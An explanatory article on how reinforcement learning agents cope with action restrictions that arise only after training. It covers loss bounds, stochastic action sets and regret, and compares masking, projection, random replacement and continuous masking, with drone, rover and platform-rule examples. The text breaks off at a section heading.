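# Can reinforcement learning agents cope with action restrictions that appear only after training?

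## What does it mean for actions to be restricted only after training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most methods assume that the program will have the same actions available after training as it had during training. That assumption often fails in practice, such as when a motor burns out or a website's operator forbids something it used to tolerate. The program then has to manage with fewer actions than it learned with, and it may or may not pick a good substitute for the one it lost.

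### Agents, rewards and values

An agent is a program that chooses actions, and its environment is what it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. For a delivery drone, the state might be its position and that of its goal, the action a heading, and the reward 1 on arrival and 0 until then. This is a Markov decision process if the state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. Often the agent receives only part of the state, called an observation.

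A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it. The aim is the largest return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, where an agent that arrives in 15 steps earns 0.86 and one that needs 17 steps earns 0.84. So a detour lowers the agent's return even if it arrives safely, and many restrictions reduce the return by forcing a detour.

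The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Because it includes the return from following that policy, it depends on an assumption about what the agent will be able to do later.

Reinforcement learning methods differ in what their networks output, and this determines what information the agent can use when an action becomes unavailable. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of every action on a finite list, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If that action is removed, the agent can take the one with the next-highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. The agent can still choose among the remaining actions, but their probabilities reflect how often the policy would take them, not the return that would follow.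 TD3 trains a network that outputs a single action, such as a heading of 5 degrees, without indicating whether 40 degrees or minus 30 would be the next best. TD3 also trains a second kind of network, a critic, which estimates action values to guide training. The agent ordinarily acts without the critic, but a designer could still consult it after training.

### The formal definition

Let A be the base action set, a term that Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, use for all the actions an agent could take if nothing were restricted. At step t some part of it, C_t, is forbidden or impossible. What remains is

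A_t = A − C_t

and the agent must choose from A_t. A deployment restriction is a rule or fault, absent during training, that puts something into C_t once the agent is in use.

The notation follows Grams (2023), *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis that tests several methods on an obstacle-avoidance task. It opens with the example of a drone that moves only forwards, by a fixed distance at each step, so its next position lies on a semicircle. For example, the base set might be every heading from −90 to 90 degrees, and an obstacle ahead might rule out everything between −20 and 35. The allowed set is then two separate pieces, from −90 to −20 and from 35 to 90. If the trained policy outputs a heading of 5 degrees, the nearest allowed heading is −20, on the left, but the shorter way round may well be on the right, and the policy's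 output doesn't show which side is shorter. Averaging two allowed headings can also produce a forbidden one. Headings of −40 and 40 are both allowed, but their average is straight ahead, which leads to a collision.

In this scheme, the environment supplies A_t along with the state at every step, so the agent need not infer it from its observations. An ordinary trained network has no input for this set, so an added step between the policy and the environment has to enforce the restriction, for example by masking (excluding forbidden actions before the choice) or projection (moving a forbidden action to the nearest allowed one).

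The set of allowed actions can also be empty. Grams permits this, since an obstacle may cover the whole semicircle. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), which studies action sets that vary at random, rules it out by assuming that some action, such as doing nothing, is always available. This assumption is harmless for a drone that can hover, but it excludes the hardest case for an aircraft that cannot.

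In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues measure how severe a restriction is by the percentage of actions it forbids, which they call the degree of restriction. In the drone example, the restriction forbids 55 of the 180 degrees of heading, or about 31 percent. This percentage is easy to compute but a poor guide to difficulty. Removing a third of the headings does no harm if they all point away from the goal, but an agent that loses only one action out of a hundred can fail completely if that action opens the only door.

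A restriction appears "only after training" if the agent has to face it without further training in the restricted environment or data from it. *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same condition for new environments as zero-shot policy transfer. The survey lets nearly everything vary between training and testing, including rewards and the way states follow one another, but it assumes that the set of actions is fixed. Its framework can still represent a broken action as one that now does nothing. An announced prohibition fits less well because the agent receives a list of permitted actions, and the framework doesn't include such an input.

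### Kinds of restriction

A momentary restriction applies only to the current step, while a persistent one also applies at later steps and so changes what the agent can achieve after its next move. Boutilier and colleagues point to both kinds in research on routing through a network with closed roads. In one version, a road that the traveller finds closed stays closed for the rest of the journey; in another, the cost of each road is drawn again at every visit to a junction. Persistence matters because the value an agent learns for an action assumes that certain other actions will be available later. If a drone can no longer turn left, the value it learned for entering a corridor whose only exit is on the left is now wrong, even though it is still allowed to enter the corridor.

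A restriction may also be fixed by what the agent observes, or it may be dynamic, meaning that it can differ between two moments when the agent observes the same thing. The legal moves in chess depend on the position on the board, so an agent that sees the board can learn them. Grams's drone faces a dynamic restriction because it does not see the obstacles, and the same position can come with different allowed headings. Dynamic restrictions arise easily when whoever sets the limits has different information from the agent. DRAMA, a software package for simulated environments, adds a component called a restrictor that gives each agent its set of allowed actions. According to the *Framework* page of DRAMA's documentation, the restrictor's observations need not be related to the agent's.

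Sometimes the agent is told about a restriction, as when it receives A_t before it chooses an action. In other cases, it discovers the restriction when it issues a command and nothing happens. Each failed attempt uses at least one step, and the agent needs some form of memory to avoid repeating it. A restriction removes items from a list when actions are discrete, and parts of a range when they are continuous, as with the drone's headings.

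These distinctions cut across one another, as real cases show.

The right front wheel of NASA's Mars rover Spirit stopped working in March 2006. The motor was "not drawing any current at all," an engineer explained in Fox News' *Mars Rover Spirit Loses Power in Wheel*. Engineers on Earth planned the rover's drives, so no reinforcement learning was involved, but the problem is similar because a machine designed for six working wheels developed a persistent fault, which engineers discovered through failure. They had Spirit drive backward, dragging the dead wheel. It was driving this way in April 2009 when it broke through a crust and sank into soft sand, according to JPL's *No Wheel Stall in Diagnostic Drive* (2009). Persistent faults are not necessarily permanent, however. JPL's *Right-Front Wheel Rotations* (2009) reports that in December 2009 the wheel turned with apparently normal motion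 for three of the four segments of a drive and then stopped again.

Chandak and colleagues mention recommender systems, where the possible recommendations vary with product availability. In online advertising, Boutilier and colleagues note, the same query from the same user can come with a different set of available ads because a campaign has expired or its budget is running low. Both restrictions are discrete and dynamic, and they are usually announced, since the system can look up what is available before it chooses.

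**A rule imposed by a platform.** PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* reported that eBay's new terms, due to take effect on 20 February 2026, forbid "buy-for-me agents" and bots driven by language models unless eBay gives permission. The old wording, quoted in Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, already barred robots and "other automated means", so the change mostly made an existing prohibition explicit. For a shopping agent, such a rule is persistent, and it is also dynamic if the product pages look the same as before. Oesterle and colleagues distinguish norms, which an agent can violate, from rules whose enforcement makes violation impossible. A clause in a user agreement is a norm, and it becomes a restriction in the formal sense of A_t once eBay blocks the traffic or the agent's operator disables the purchase.

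An administrator revokes a software agent's permission to write to a folder, and the agent's next attempt to save a file there returns an error. The restriction is discrete and lasts until someone restores the permission. The agent learns of it in advance only if someone tells it.

### Two neighbouring problems

Constrained reinforcement learning sounds similar, but Grams calls it a fundamentally different problem. There the agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward, and must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a limit. It learns the costs and which actions are acceptable by trying them, so violations are inevitable. When actions are restricted after training, the agent cannot take an action outside A_t, and the only open question is how well it does with the actions that remain.

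A deployment restriction only removes actions, whereas in other settings an agent may also encounter new ones, such as a tool that someone installs after training. Under a restriction, every action in A_t was available during training, so the agent had a chance to learn about it, though it may have rarely tried the action if a better one was always available.

### Four measures

Suppose a policy earns an average return U without restrictions and R with them. Let U_max and R_max be the best returns that any policy could earn in the two conditions. Four quantities then describe how the policy copes:

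- The **restriction drop** is U − R, what the policy loses when the restrictions arrive. It is built like the generalisation gap of Kirk and colleagues, which is the return in training minus the return in testing.
- The **restricted optimum** is R_max.
- The **shortfall** is R_max − R, the distance between the policy and the best that was still possible. It is a form of regret, the usual name for the gap between a policy and a reference policy.
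- The **training benefit** compares two policies under the same restrictions: the return of one that trained with restrictions minus the return of one that trained without.

The drop is the easiest to measure and the easiest to misread. Take a policy that was optimal without restrictions, so that U = U_max. Adding and subtracting R_max gives

U_max − R = (U_max − R_max) + (R_max − R)

The first bracket is an unavoidable loss. No training could remove it, because it depends on the task and the restrictions, not on the policy. The second bracket is the shortfall. Neither bracket can be negative as long as the restrictions only remove actions and leave the rewards, the dynamics and the agent's information about the state unchanged.

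The drone example illustrates this, using invented step counts and the discount factor of 0.99. Without obstacles, the best policy arrives in 15 steps and earns 0.860. With obstacles, the best possible route takes 17 steps and earns 0.843, but the policy trained without obstacles takes 25 steps and earns 0.778. Its return drops by 0.082, of which 0.017 was unavoidable and 0.065 is shortfall. If the best remaining route had also taken 25 steps, the drop would have been the same, but all of it would have been unavoidable.

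That equation assumes the policy was optimal before the restriction, and few trained policies are. For the others, the drop equals the unavoidable loss plus the shortfall, minus the return the policy was already losing without restrictions (U_max − U). A bad policy can therefore show a small drop because it had little return to lose. The drop can even be negative. If a drone flies at random and a restriction removes the headings that lead away from the goal, its return goes up.

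In the definition of the restricted optimum, "any policy" must mean any policy with the same information as the agent. A planner with a map of all the obstacles will beat an agent that learns only which headings are open at the current step, so the gap between them would reflect the agent's lack of information as well as its poor choices.

Suppose another drone trains among obstacles and arrives in 18 steps, for a return of 0.835. The training benefit is then 0.057. This benefit cannot exceed the shortfall of the policy trained without restrictions, which is 0.065 here, because no policy can beat the restricted optimum. If that shortfall is close to zero, training with restrictions can add almost nothing. A large shortfall leaves room for improvement, but the benefit can still be zero or negative if the restrictions made the task harder for the second agent to learn.

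## When do values learned without restrictions still pick the best remaining action?

An agent trained perfectly without restrictions knows Q_full(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with every action available. If a restriction lasts for a single step, the allowed action with the highest Q_full is optimal. But that action can be a very bad choice if the restriction also holds later, because its Q_full may depend on actions that the agent will no longer have.

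### A restriction that lasts one step

Whatever allowed action the agent takes now, it will have the whole base action set again from the next state onwards. Its expected return is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state without restrictions:

r(s, a) + γ E[V_full(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and V_full(s′) is the highest Q_full in s′. This expression also defines Q_full(s, a), so the value the agent learned for each allowed action is still exactly right, and the allowed action with the highest value achieves the restricted optimum. The shortfall is zero, even if the restriction removes 99 of 100 actions. The agent's return may still fall a long way, but all of that loss is unavoidable.

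The argument covers only an isolated restriction. If momentary restrictions keep recurring, the agent's later choices are restricted too, so the learned values are too high.

### A restriction that persists

A small example shows what can go wrong. From the start state, going left leads to a state with two actions, where a gives a reward of 10 and b gives 0. Going right always gives 8. Without discounting, the agent learns that left is worth 10 and right is worth 8.

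If a restriction blocks left once, the agent goes right and gets 8, which is the best it can do.

Now suppose the restriction blocks action a throughout. Left and right are both allowed at the start, and the agent goes left because it learned that left is worth 10. Only b is available there, so it gets 0. The best policy under this restriction goes right for 8, so 2 of the 10-point drop was unavoidable and 8 is shortfall. The agent makes its mistake one step before the mask removes anything. It then correctly takes the only available action, so an evaluator who checked only the steps with a blocked action would find no errors.

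Finally, suppose a is available with probability p, and the agent finds out on arrival. Left is now worth 10p on average, so it is the better choice only when p is above 0.8. The masked agent goes left regardless. At p = 0.9 this is still the better choice, although left is worth 9, not the 10 the agent learned. At p = 0.5 the agent averages 5 when it could have had 8.

Values learned without restrictions remain a good guide when the lost actions have close substitutes. If the left-hand state also had an action c that always gave a reward of 9, going left would be worth 10p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + p. That is more than 8 for every p, so going left would be the best choice even if a were never available.

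### A bound on the loss

The definitions are enough to derive a limit on the loss. Take a fixed restriction, one that always allows the same actions in a given state. Let V_res(s) be the best return from state s under the restriction, and Q_res(s, a) the return from taking an allowed action a and then acting as well as the restriction permits. Suppose that the restriction lowers the optimal value of every state by at most d:

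0 ≤ V_full(s) − V_res(s) ≤ d

The restriction affects the value of an allowed action only through the next state, and the agent discounts that state by γ. So for every allowed action

0 ≤ Q_full(s, a) − Q_res(s, a) ≤ γd

Let m be the masked choice in state s, and k the action that is really best under the restriction. Then

Q_res(s, m) ≥ Q_full(s, m) − γd ≥ Q_full(s, k) − γd ≥ Q_res(s, k) − γd

The middle step holds because m has the highest Q_full of all allowed actions, and the other two follow from the line before. One masked choice therefore costs at most γd, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards. It doesn't, of course, since it makes a masked choice at every step. Let L be the largest loss from any starting state. The first choice costs at most γd, and from the next state on the agent loses at most L, discounted once:

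L ≤ γd + γL, and so L ≤ γd / (1 − γ)

The same bound also follows from a standard result. According to *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), an agent that acts greedily on state values that are off by at most α loses at most 2γα/(1 − γ). Subtracting d/2 from every unrestricted state value doesn't change which action looks best, and it brings each value within d/2 of the correct restricted one. Setting α = d/2 then gives a loss of at most γd/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, analysed this kind of loss to find out whether approximate values could have catastrophic effects on performance.

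The bound is often too loose to be useful. In the drone example with γ = 0.99, the obstacles caused an unavoidable loss of 0.017 from the starting position, so d is at least 0.017 and the bound is at least 1.68, even though no policy in that task can get a return above 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for a mistake at every step, but in the left-or-right example only one choice matters. The value of the left-hand state in that example falls from 10 to 0, so d is 10. The limit for a single choice is also 10, which is not far above the actual loss of 8.

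If the restriction lowers the value of every state by at least c and at most d, the same derivation gives a more informative bound on the loss, γ(d − c)/(1 − γ). A restriction that lowers every state's value by the same amount therefore leaves the ranking of the allowed actions intact, however large that amount is. The masked choice goes wrong when a restriction lowers the value of some states much more than others and the agent can't identify those states.

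### Actions that come and go at random

Boutilier and colleagues worked out the right values when action availability is random. In their model, a Markov decision process with stochastic action sets, the environment draws a set of available actions each time the agent reaches a state. The probabilities may differ between states, but they don't depend on earlier events.

Their own example has two states. In the first, the agent can Stay or Go to the second state, and it earns 1/2 either way. In the second, Down earns 0 and Up earns 1, and both lead back to the first. Up is available only with probability p. An agent that assumes Up is always available alternates between the states, earning 1/2 in the first and an average of p in the second. If p is below 1/2, an agent that allows for the restriction stays in the first state and earns 1/2 every step. At p = 0.2, the first agent averages 0.35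 per step, 30 percent less than the second.

One way to find the best policy is to include the set of available actions in the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. But with n actions, each original state then becomes as many as 2^n states. A shop choosing among 100 products to recommend could have about 10^30 versions of every state.

Boutilier and colleagues avoid this by changing the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow it. The ordinary version is

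V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

and the modified version is

V(s) = average over available sets of { max over available a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)] }

The agent still takes the best available action, but the value of a state is now an average over the sets of actions that might be available there. The expression in square brackets is the action value. It doesn't depend on the set available now, because once the agent has acted, the environment draws a fresh set in the next state.

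An optimal policy therefore needs only one ranking of the actions in each state, and the agent takes the highest-ranked action that is available. Each action has a single value in that state, whichever other actions are available, so the policy never has to prefer action j to action k with one available set and k to j with another. With ten actions, one ranking replaces a separate decision for each of the 1,023 possible non-empty sets.

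Masking applies a ranking too, so a masked agent already has a policy of the right form. The trouble is that the ranking may be the wrong one, since the correct order depends on how often actions are available in later states. If actions come and go independently of one another, the formula is simple. Rank the actions in a state by value, and let ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on be the probabilities that each is available. The agent takes the first with probability ρ_1, the second with probability (1 − ρ_1)ρ_2, and so on down the list, so

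V(s) = ρ_1 Q_1 + (1 − ρ_1) ρ_2 Q_2 + (1 − ρ_1)(1 − ρ_2) ρ_3 Q_3 + …

For the left-hand state in the earlier example, this gives 10p + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p. When p, the availability of a, falls below 0.8, right ranks above left at the start, although nothing has changed at the start itself.

Boutilier and colleagues also computed routes on a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area. A bridge was open with probability p, every other road was open with probability 0.5, and the traveller could wait for a constant penalty. As p fell, the best policy used routes with more alternatives, and its expected travel time rose gradually. A policy that assumed every road would be open, and took its best available option at each junction, did not adapt in this way. This is one journey on one map, but like the small examples, it shows that when actions are unreliable, a route with good fallback options can be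 better than a nominally shorter one.

The single ranking of actions depends on the assumption that the actions available now give no information about which will be available later, and many real restrictions violate it. If a drone cannot turn left because a motor has failed, it probably won't be able to turn left at the next step either. The values of its remaining actions then depend on which actions are missing now, so which of two headings is better may depend on whether a third is available.

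### What the learning algorithms guarantee

Q-learning, the method behind deep Q-networks, needs a small change to learn the corrected values. After each step, it moves its estimate for the last action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Boutilier and colleagues choose that best action only from those available in the next state, so the training data must record the available set at every step. They proved that the estimates then converge to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and continued trials of every action in every state. It also assumes a separate estimate for each state-action pair.

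Large problems need a neural network or some other function that shares parameters between states, and then the guarantee fails. Chandak and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which every reward is 0, so every correct value is 0. The estimate for moving right is θ in the left state and 2θ in the right state, and θ starts at −5. Suppose the agent trains repeatedly on one transition, a move to the right after which only the right action is available. Each update moves θ towards 2θ, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it goes from −5 to −5.5, then to −6.05, and continues towards minus infinity. Ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the restriction, settles at −4 on the same data, which is also wrong because the correct value is 0.

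Their alternative adjusts the policy directly to increase its return. Under standard smoothness conditions, it converges to a point where small adjustments no longer improve the policy, though that may not be the best policy overall. They tested it on three tasks, with 30 runs each: the San Francisco routing problem, a maze with 16 unreliable actuators, and recommendations from 100 products. Modified Q-learning did slightly better in routing, where each state and action had its own parameter. In the maze it was more erratic, but it eventually matched the alternative when each action was available 80 percent of the time. In the recommendation task it levelled off at a worse policy.

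All of these agents experienced random restrictions during training, so the guarantees don't cover an agent that first faces a restriction after training. That agent learned its values with an availability of 1 for every action, and it has no data to correct them with.

### How much experience does it take to learn?

Related theory concerns how much reward an agent must lose before it has learned to cope with changing action sets. Cumulative regret measures this loss by adding up the agent's shortfall over all of training.

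The simplest version of the problem has no states. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown rewards. In a sleeping bandit problem, some of the actions are unavailable in each round. The agent's choice has no effect on later rounds, so every restriction is effectively a one-step restriction, and an agent that knew the rewards would take the best available action. *Regret Bounds for Sleeping Experts and Bandits* (Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma, 2010) compares the learner with the best fixed ordering of the actions and gives algorithms that come close to the lowest regret possible.

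*Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) lets an adversary choose both the available actions and their losses. The regret, measured against each action separately, grows with the square root of the number of actions available per round but only slightly with the total number of actions. *Dying Experts* (2019) treats the narrower problem of actions that disappear permanently. Knowing the order in which they will disappear reduces the achievable regret by only a factor of the square root of log K for K actions.

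Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning*, bring states back in. Take a problem with S states, N actions and K episodes of H steps each, in which restrictions vary but the results of each action stay the same. If the agent learns at the start of an episode what will be available in every state at every step, its regret grows roughly as

√(S N H³ K)

This is the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a restriction doesn't change where an action leads. What the agent learned about an action under one set of restrictions is still true under another. The algorithm therefore keeps its estimates of where actions lead, but it has to recompute the values for each episode because the previous ones were computed for different restrictions.

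The same distinction applies to restrictions after training. An agent that has a model of where its actions lead, and is told that action a will be blocked throughout, can work backwards, find that the left-hand state is now worth 0, and go right. A deep Q-network stores only the values, so it cannot do this without a separate model or more training.

The 2025 result contains extra terms that dominate unless the number of episodes is large. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removes them. Its bound also holds if an adversary chooses each episode's restrictions from a list of L possibilities, but it is then larger by a factor of √(log L).

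Learning can be far slower if the agent discovers what is available only on reaching each state, and availability depends on what was available before. Drago and colleagues proved that in the worst case any algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as

√(H K 2^(N/2))

The proof uses a task in which each action disappears once the agent has used it. After N/2 steps, the agent has used half of its N actions. Chance then decides whether it gets a winning or a losing final move. The odds are even for every possible set of remaining actions except one, where they are slightly better, and the agent can find that set only by trying the others. With 4 actions there are 6 possible sets, with 20 there are 184,756, and with 40 there are about 138 billion. Nothing learned about one set helps with another, so no method avoids the search.

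This exponential factor arises because each set of available actions depends on the past. If each set is independent of the past, action values do not depend on the current set, and the factor disappears from the main term. It remains in a smaller term in the algorithm of Drago and colleagues, because they estimate the probability of every possible set. Chen and Zhang remove this exponential term by averaging the value of the best available action over the sets the agent has seen.

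Chen and Zhang also ran a small simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and 20,000 episodes, and averaged the results over five runs. The agent that knew each episode's restrictions in advance had the lowest regret, the one that saw only the currently available actions did worse, and the one that ignored restrictions did worst. The task has only two patterns of restriction, and only one of the ten states ever offers more than one allowed action, so the agents' ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

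These results describe agents that can learn over many restricted episodes. An agent first restricted at deployment has no such episodes to learn from, and its unrestricted training provides no data on how the available actions change over time. If availability depends on past events in a complicated way, as in the example of actions that disappear with use, a policy from unrestricted training will find the best response only by luck.

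### Accurate second-best values

So far we have assumed that the agent knows Q_full exactly. A trained network only estimates it, and its estimates for actions other than the top-ranked one may be poor. Suppose three actions have true values of 10, 8 and 3, and the network estimates them at 10, 5 and 6. Without restrictions, the agent takes the first action, which is the best one. If a restriction removes that action, the agent takes the third and gets 3 when it could have got 8. Testing the policy without restrictions wouldn't reveal this error, because the agent would always take the first action.

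Training tends to leave errors of this kind because an agent collects most of its data on the actions it already prefers. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but real training stops after a finite number of steps. A detour may also take the agent into states it seldom visited in training, where all the estimates are poor. A critic like the one in TD3 estimates the return from following the current policy, so its ranking of actions may also be wrong if the agent later departs from that policy.

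The loss bound can include these errors. If the estimated value of every allowed action is off by at most ε, the agent may overrate one action by ε and underrate a better one by ε, which costs up to 2ε more per choice. The total loss is then at most

(γd + 2ε) / (1 − γ)

The agent still picks the best allowed action if the error in each learned value is less than half the gap between that action and the next best allowed one. Small errors are therefore most likely to change the choice when several actions are nearly equal, but a wrong choice then loses little value.

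### Knowing what is blocked

The agent also needs to know which actions are available, and its best first move depends on when it finds out. Drago and colleagues give an example with two routes. The safe route carries a penalty of 2. The other has no penalty at first but leads to a gate, which is open with probability p at each step. Waiting at a closed gate carries a penalty of 1 per step, and trying to go through it carries a penalty of 2, because a controller overrides the attempt and holds the agent in place.

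At p = 0.5, an agent that knows in advance when the gate will open has an average cost of 0.75. If the agent sees whether the gate is open only on reaching it, the average cost is 1. An agent that never sees the gate's state has to keep trying, and its average cost is 2, the same as the safe route. An agent that can see the gate on arrival should risk it whenever p is above 1/3, while one that never sees its state should do so only when p is above 1/2. Between those two probabilities, the best first move depends only on whether the agent will be able to see what is blocked.

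## How is a restriction imposed on a policy that never met one?

A policy trained without restrictions will keep choosing forbidden actions unless something prevents it. Masking removes those actions before the agent chooses. Projection and random replacement let the agent choose freely, then replace a forbidden choice with an allowed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) divides the methods this way and gives a formula for each.

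Suppose a drone can turn by up to 110 degrees to either side, so its base action set runs from −110 to 110, and an obstacle blocks every heading between −20 and 40. This leaves 90 degrees on the left and 70 on the right, or 160 of the original 220. The trained policy outputs 0, which would send the drone straight into the obstacle.

### Discrete masking

Discrete masking requires a finite list of actions. With nine evenly spaced headings, a deep Q-network estimates values for −110, −82.5, −55, −27.5, 0, 27.5, 55, 82.5 and 110 degrees. The obstacle rules out 0 and 27.5, and the agent picks the highest-valued of the other seven. If the estimates are 0.80 for −27.5, 0.83 for 55 and lower for the rest (invented numbers), the drone turns right by 55 degrees, although −27.5 is closer to its original heading. The method can find the better side of the obstacle because it compares estimated returns.

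A drawback of the list is that it omits −20, a heading that just clears the obstacle. Grams notes that too few headings can make some positions unreachable, while too many can make learning slower and more difficult.

PPO has no action values to compare. Its network gives each action a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(l_a) / (sum of exp(l_b) over all actions b)

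*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates masking with four actions whose logits are all 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. To forbid the third action, the mask replaces that action's logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability becomes practically zero, and the other three probabilities rise to one third each.

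Masking divides each remaining probability by the sum of the remaining probabilities. If four actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and a restriction removes the first, the others become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Their proportions stay the same, but now determine every choice the agent makes. During training they affected only about one choice in ten, so there was little pressure to get them right.

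Training can also push down an action that the agent will need later. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe an agent that has to walk right along a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is useless in the corridor, so each update there lowers its probability. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so its probability at the staircase falls too, before the agent has ever been there. With n equally likely actions at the start, they prove for a simplified network that this probability is at most

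e^(−K) / n

where K adds up the suppression over all the updates so far. With ten actions and K = 5, that is less than 0.07 percent.

The theorem concerns actions that are invalid in the states the agent visits, but actions that are allowed but bad there could lose probability in the same way. Suppose a drone trains in open air, where it never has a reason to turn sharply. If an obstacle later makes a sharp turn the best option, the mask removes the blocked headings but doesn't restore the probability that the sharp turn lost in training.

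The mask also has to stay on for as long as the restriction lasts, because the network never learns to avoid the masked action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) calls this kind of masking "gradient-free" because a masked logit receives no update even if training continues. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from agents that had trained with it in a strategy game, the average return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17.

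Something must therefore supply the mask at every step. Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to predict from its observations which actions are valid, so the agent can later act without a supplied mask, though its performance falls by about 2 percent. This works only if the observation shows whether an action is valid, so it cannot help with a dynamic restriction.

If a restriction forbids every action, the mask replaces all the logits with the same number. The softmax then makes all the actions equally likely, and the agent picks a forbidden one at random without any error message. The software has to check for this case separately.

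Some problems have too many possible actions to list. An operator assigning waiting customers to servers, for example, must choose among all the combinations that capacity and compatibility allow. In *Bellman–Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to output scores that estimate how an action's effects on the system change later returns. An optimisation program then finds the allowed assignment with the best total score. If a server fails after training, the program can leave it out and solve the problem again. But the scores still come from training, so they may overrate a queue that only the failed server could clear.

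### Projection

Projection replaces a forbidden action a with the allowed action closest to it:

a′ = the allowed action b with the smallest distance between a and b

In the example, −20 is 20 degrees from the policy's output and 40 is 40 degrees away, so the drone flies at −20. Projection leaves an output unchanged if it is already allowed. Safety filters often combine projection with a check on whether an action would lead to a violation later.

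Projection needs a measure of distance between actions. Headings have an obvious one, but Krasowski and colleagues point out that discrete actions may have none. For example, if a shopping agent may no longer press "buy", it is unclear whether "add to basket" or "leave the page" is closer.

Even with a good distance measure, the closest allowed heading may lead the longer way round the obstacle. The best action may also lie well inside an allowed interval, but projection moves a forbidden action only to the interval's edge.

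*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. This guarantees that each policy output has a single closest allowed action. The drone's allowed set isn't convex because it has a gap, and an output of 10 degrees is 30 degrees from both edges of that gap. An output of 9 sends the drone to −20, while 11 sends it to 40, so a tiny change in the policy's output can put the drone on the other side of the obstacle.

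Markgraf and colleagues also describe what they call action aliasing, in which many forbidden actions become the same allowed one. Here every output between −20 and 10 becomes −20. This makes learning harder, since the agent gets the same reward for all of them. Aliasing affects training differently depending on whether the designer treats projection as part of the environment or builds it into the policy. For a policy that has finished training, this choice doesn't change the executed action.

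### Random replacement

Random replacement also leaves allowed actions alone, but it replaces a forbidden one with a uniform draw from the allowed set. The drone's new heading can be anywhere in the 160 allowed degrees, and it is on the left 56 percent of the time and on the right 44 percent. Only a quarter of the draws fall within 20 degrees of the obstacle's edges, so most turn the drone much further than necessary. If the policy's next output is also forbidden, the method draws again, and the drone may swerve to the other side.

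The method needs no action values or measure of distance, so it is a useful baseline. A method that uses what the policy learned well should outperform it. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a version that always substitutes an action, such as braking, from a failsafe controller. This may be the only practical option when there isn't enough time to compute the full set of allowed actions.

### Continuous masking

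Continuous masking shrinks the whole range of outputs to fit the allowed range. For a single allowed interval, Krasowski and colleagues give the formula

a′ = low′ + (a − low) × (high′ − low′) / (high − low)

where low and high are the ends of the full range, and low′ and high′ are the ends of the allowed one. Grams extends this to several intervals by joining them end to end, rescaling the output to their combined length and then moving the intervals back to their original positions.

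The drone's output of 0 is 110 degrees from the left end of the range. Multiplying 110 by 160/220 gives 80, so the drone takes a heading of −30, which is 80 degrees from the left end.

The same calculation applies to outputs that were already allowed. An output of 60 lies 170 degrees from the left end, and rescaling shrinks that distance to about 123.6 degrees. The left interval takes up 90 of these, and the remaining 33.6 extend into the right interval from 40, so the drone flies at about 73.6. A policy that never trained with the rescaling therefore misses its intended heading by about 13.6 degrees. In this example, only outputs of −110 and 110 stay the same, whereas projection and random replacement leave all allowed outputs unchanged.

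To fly at 60 under this restriction, the policy would have to output 41.25 instead of 60. It can only make this adjustment if its network receives the restriction as an input. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020) build such a network, ConstraintNet, in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*. In one example, it locates the nose in a photograph of a face. Its input includes a triangle that contains the nose, and its last layer forces the answer inside that triangle. During training they vary the triangle for the same photograph, so the network learns to give the same position whichever triangle it receives. A policy trained without restrictions has not learned to adjust its output in this way.

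*CAMEL* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It trains a version of TD3 with a continuous mask that is active only some of the time, so the policy learns to act both with and without the rescaling. But here too, the mask is applied during training.

### Cutting the forbidden part out of a distribution

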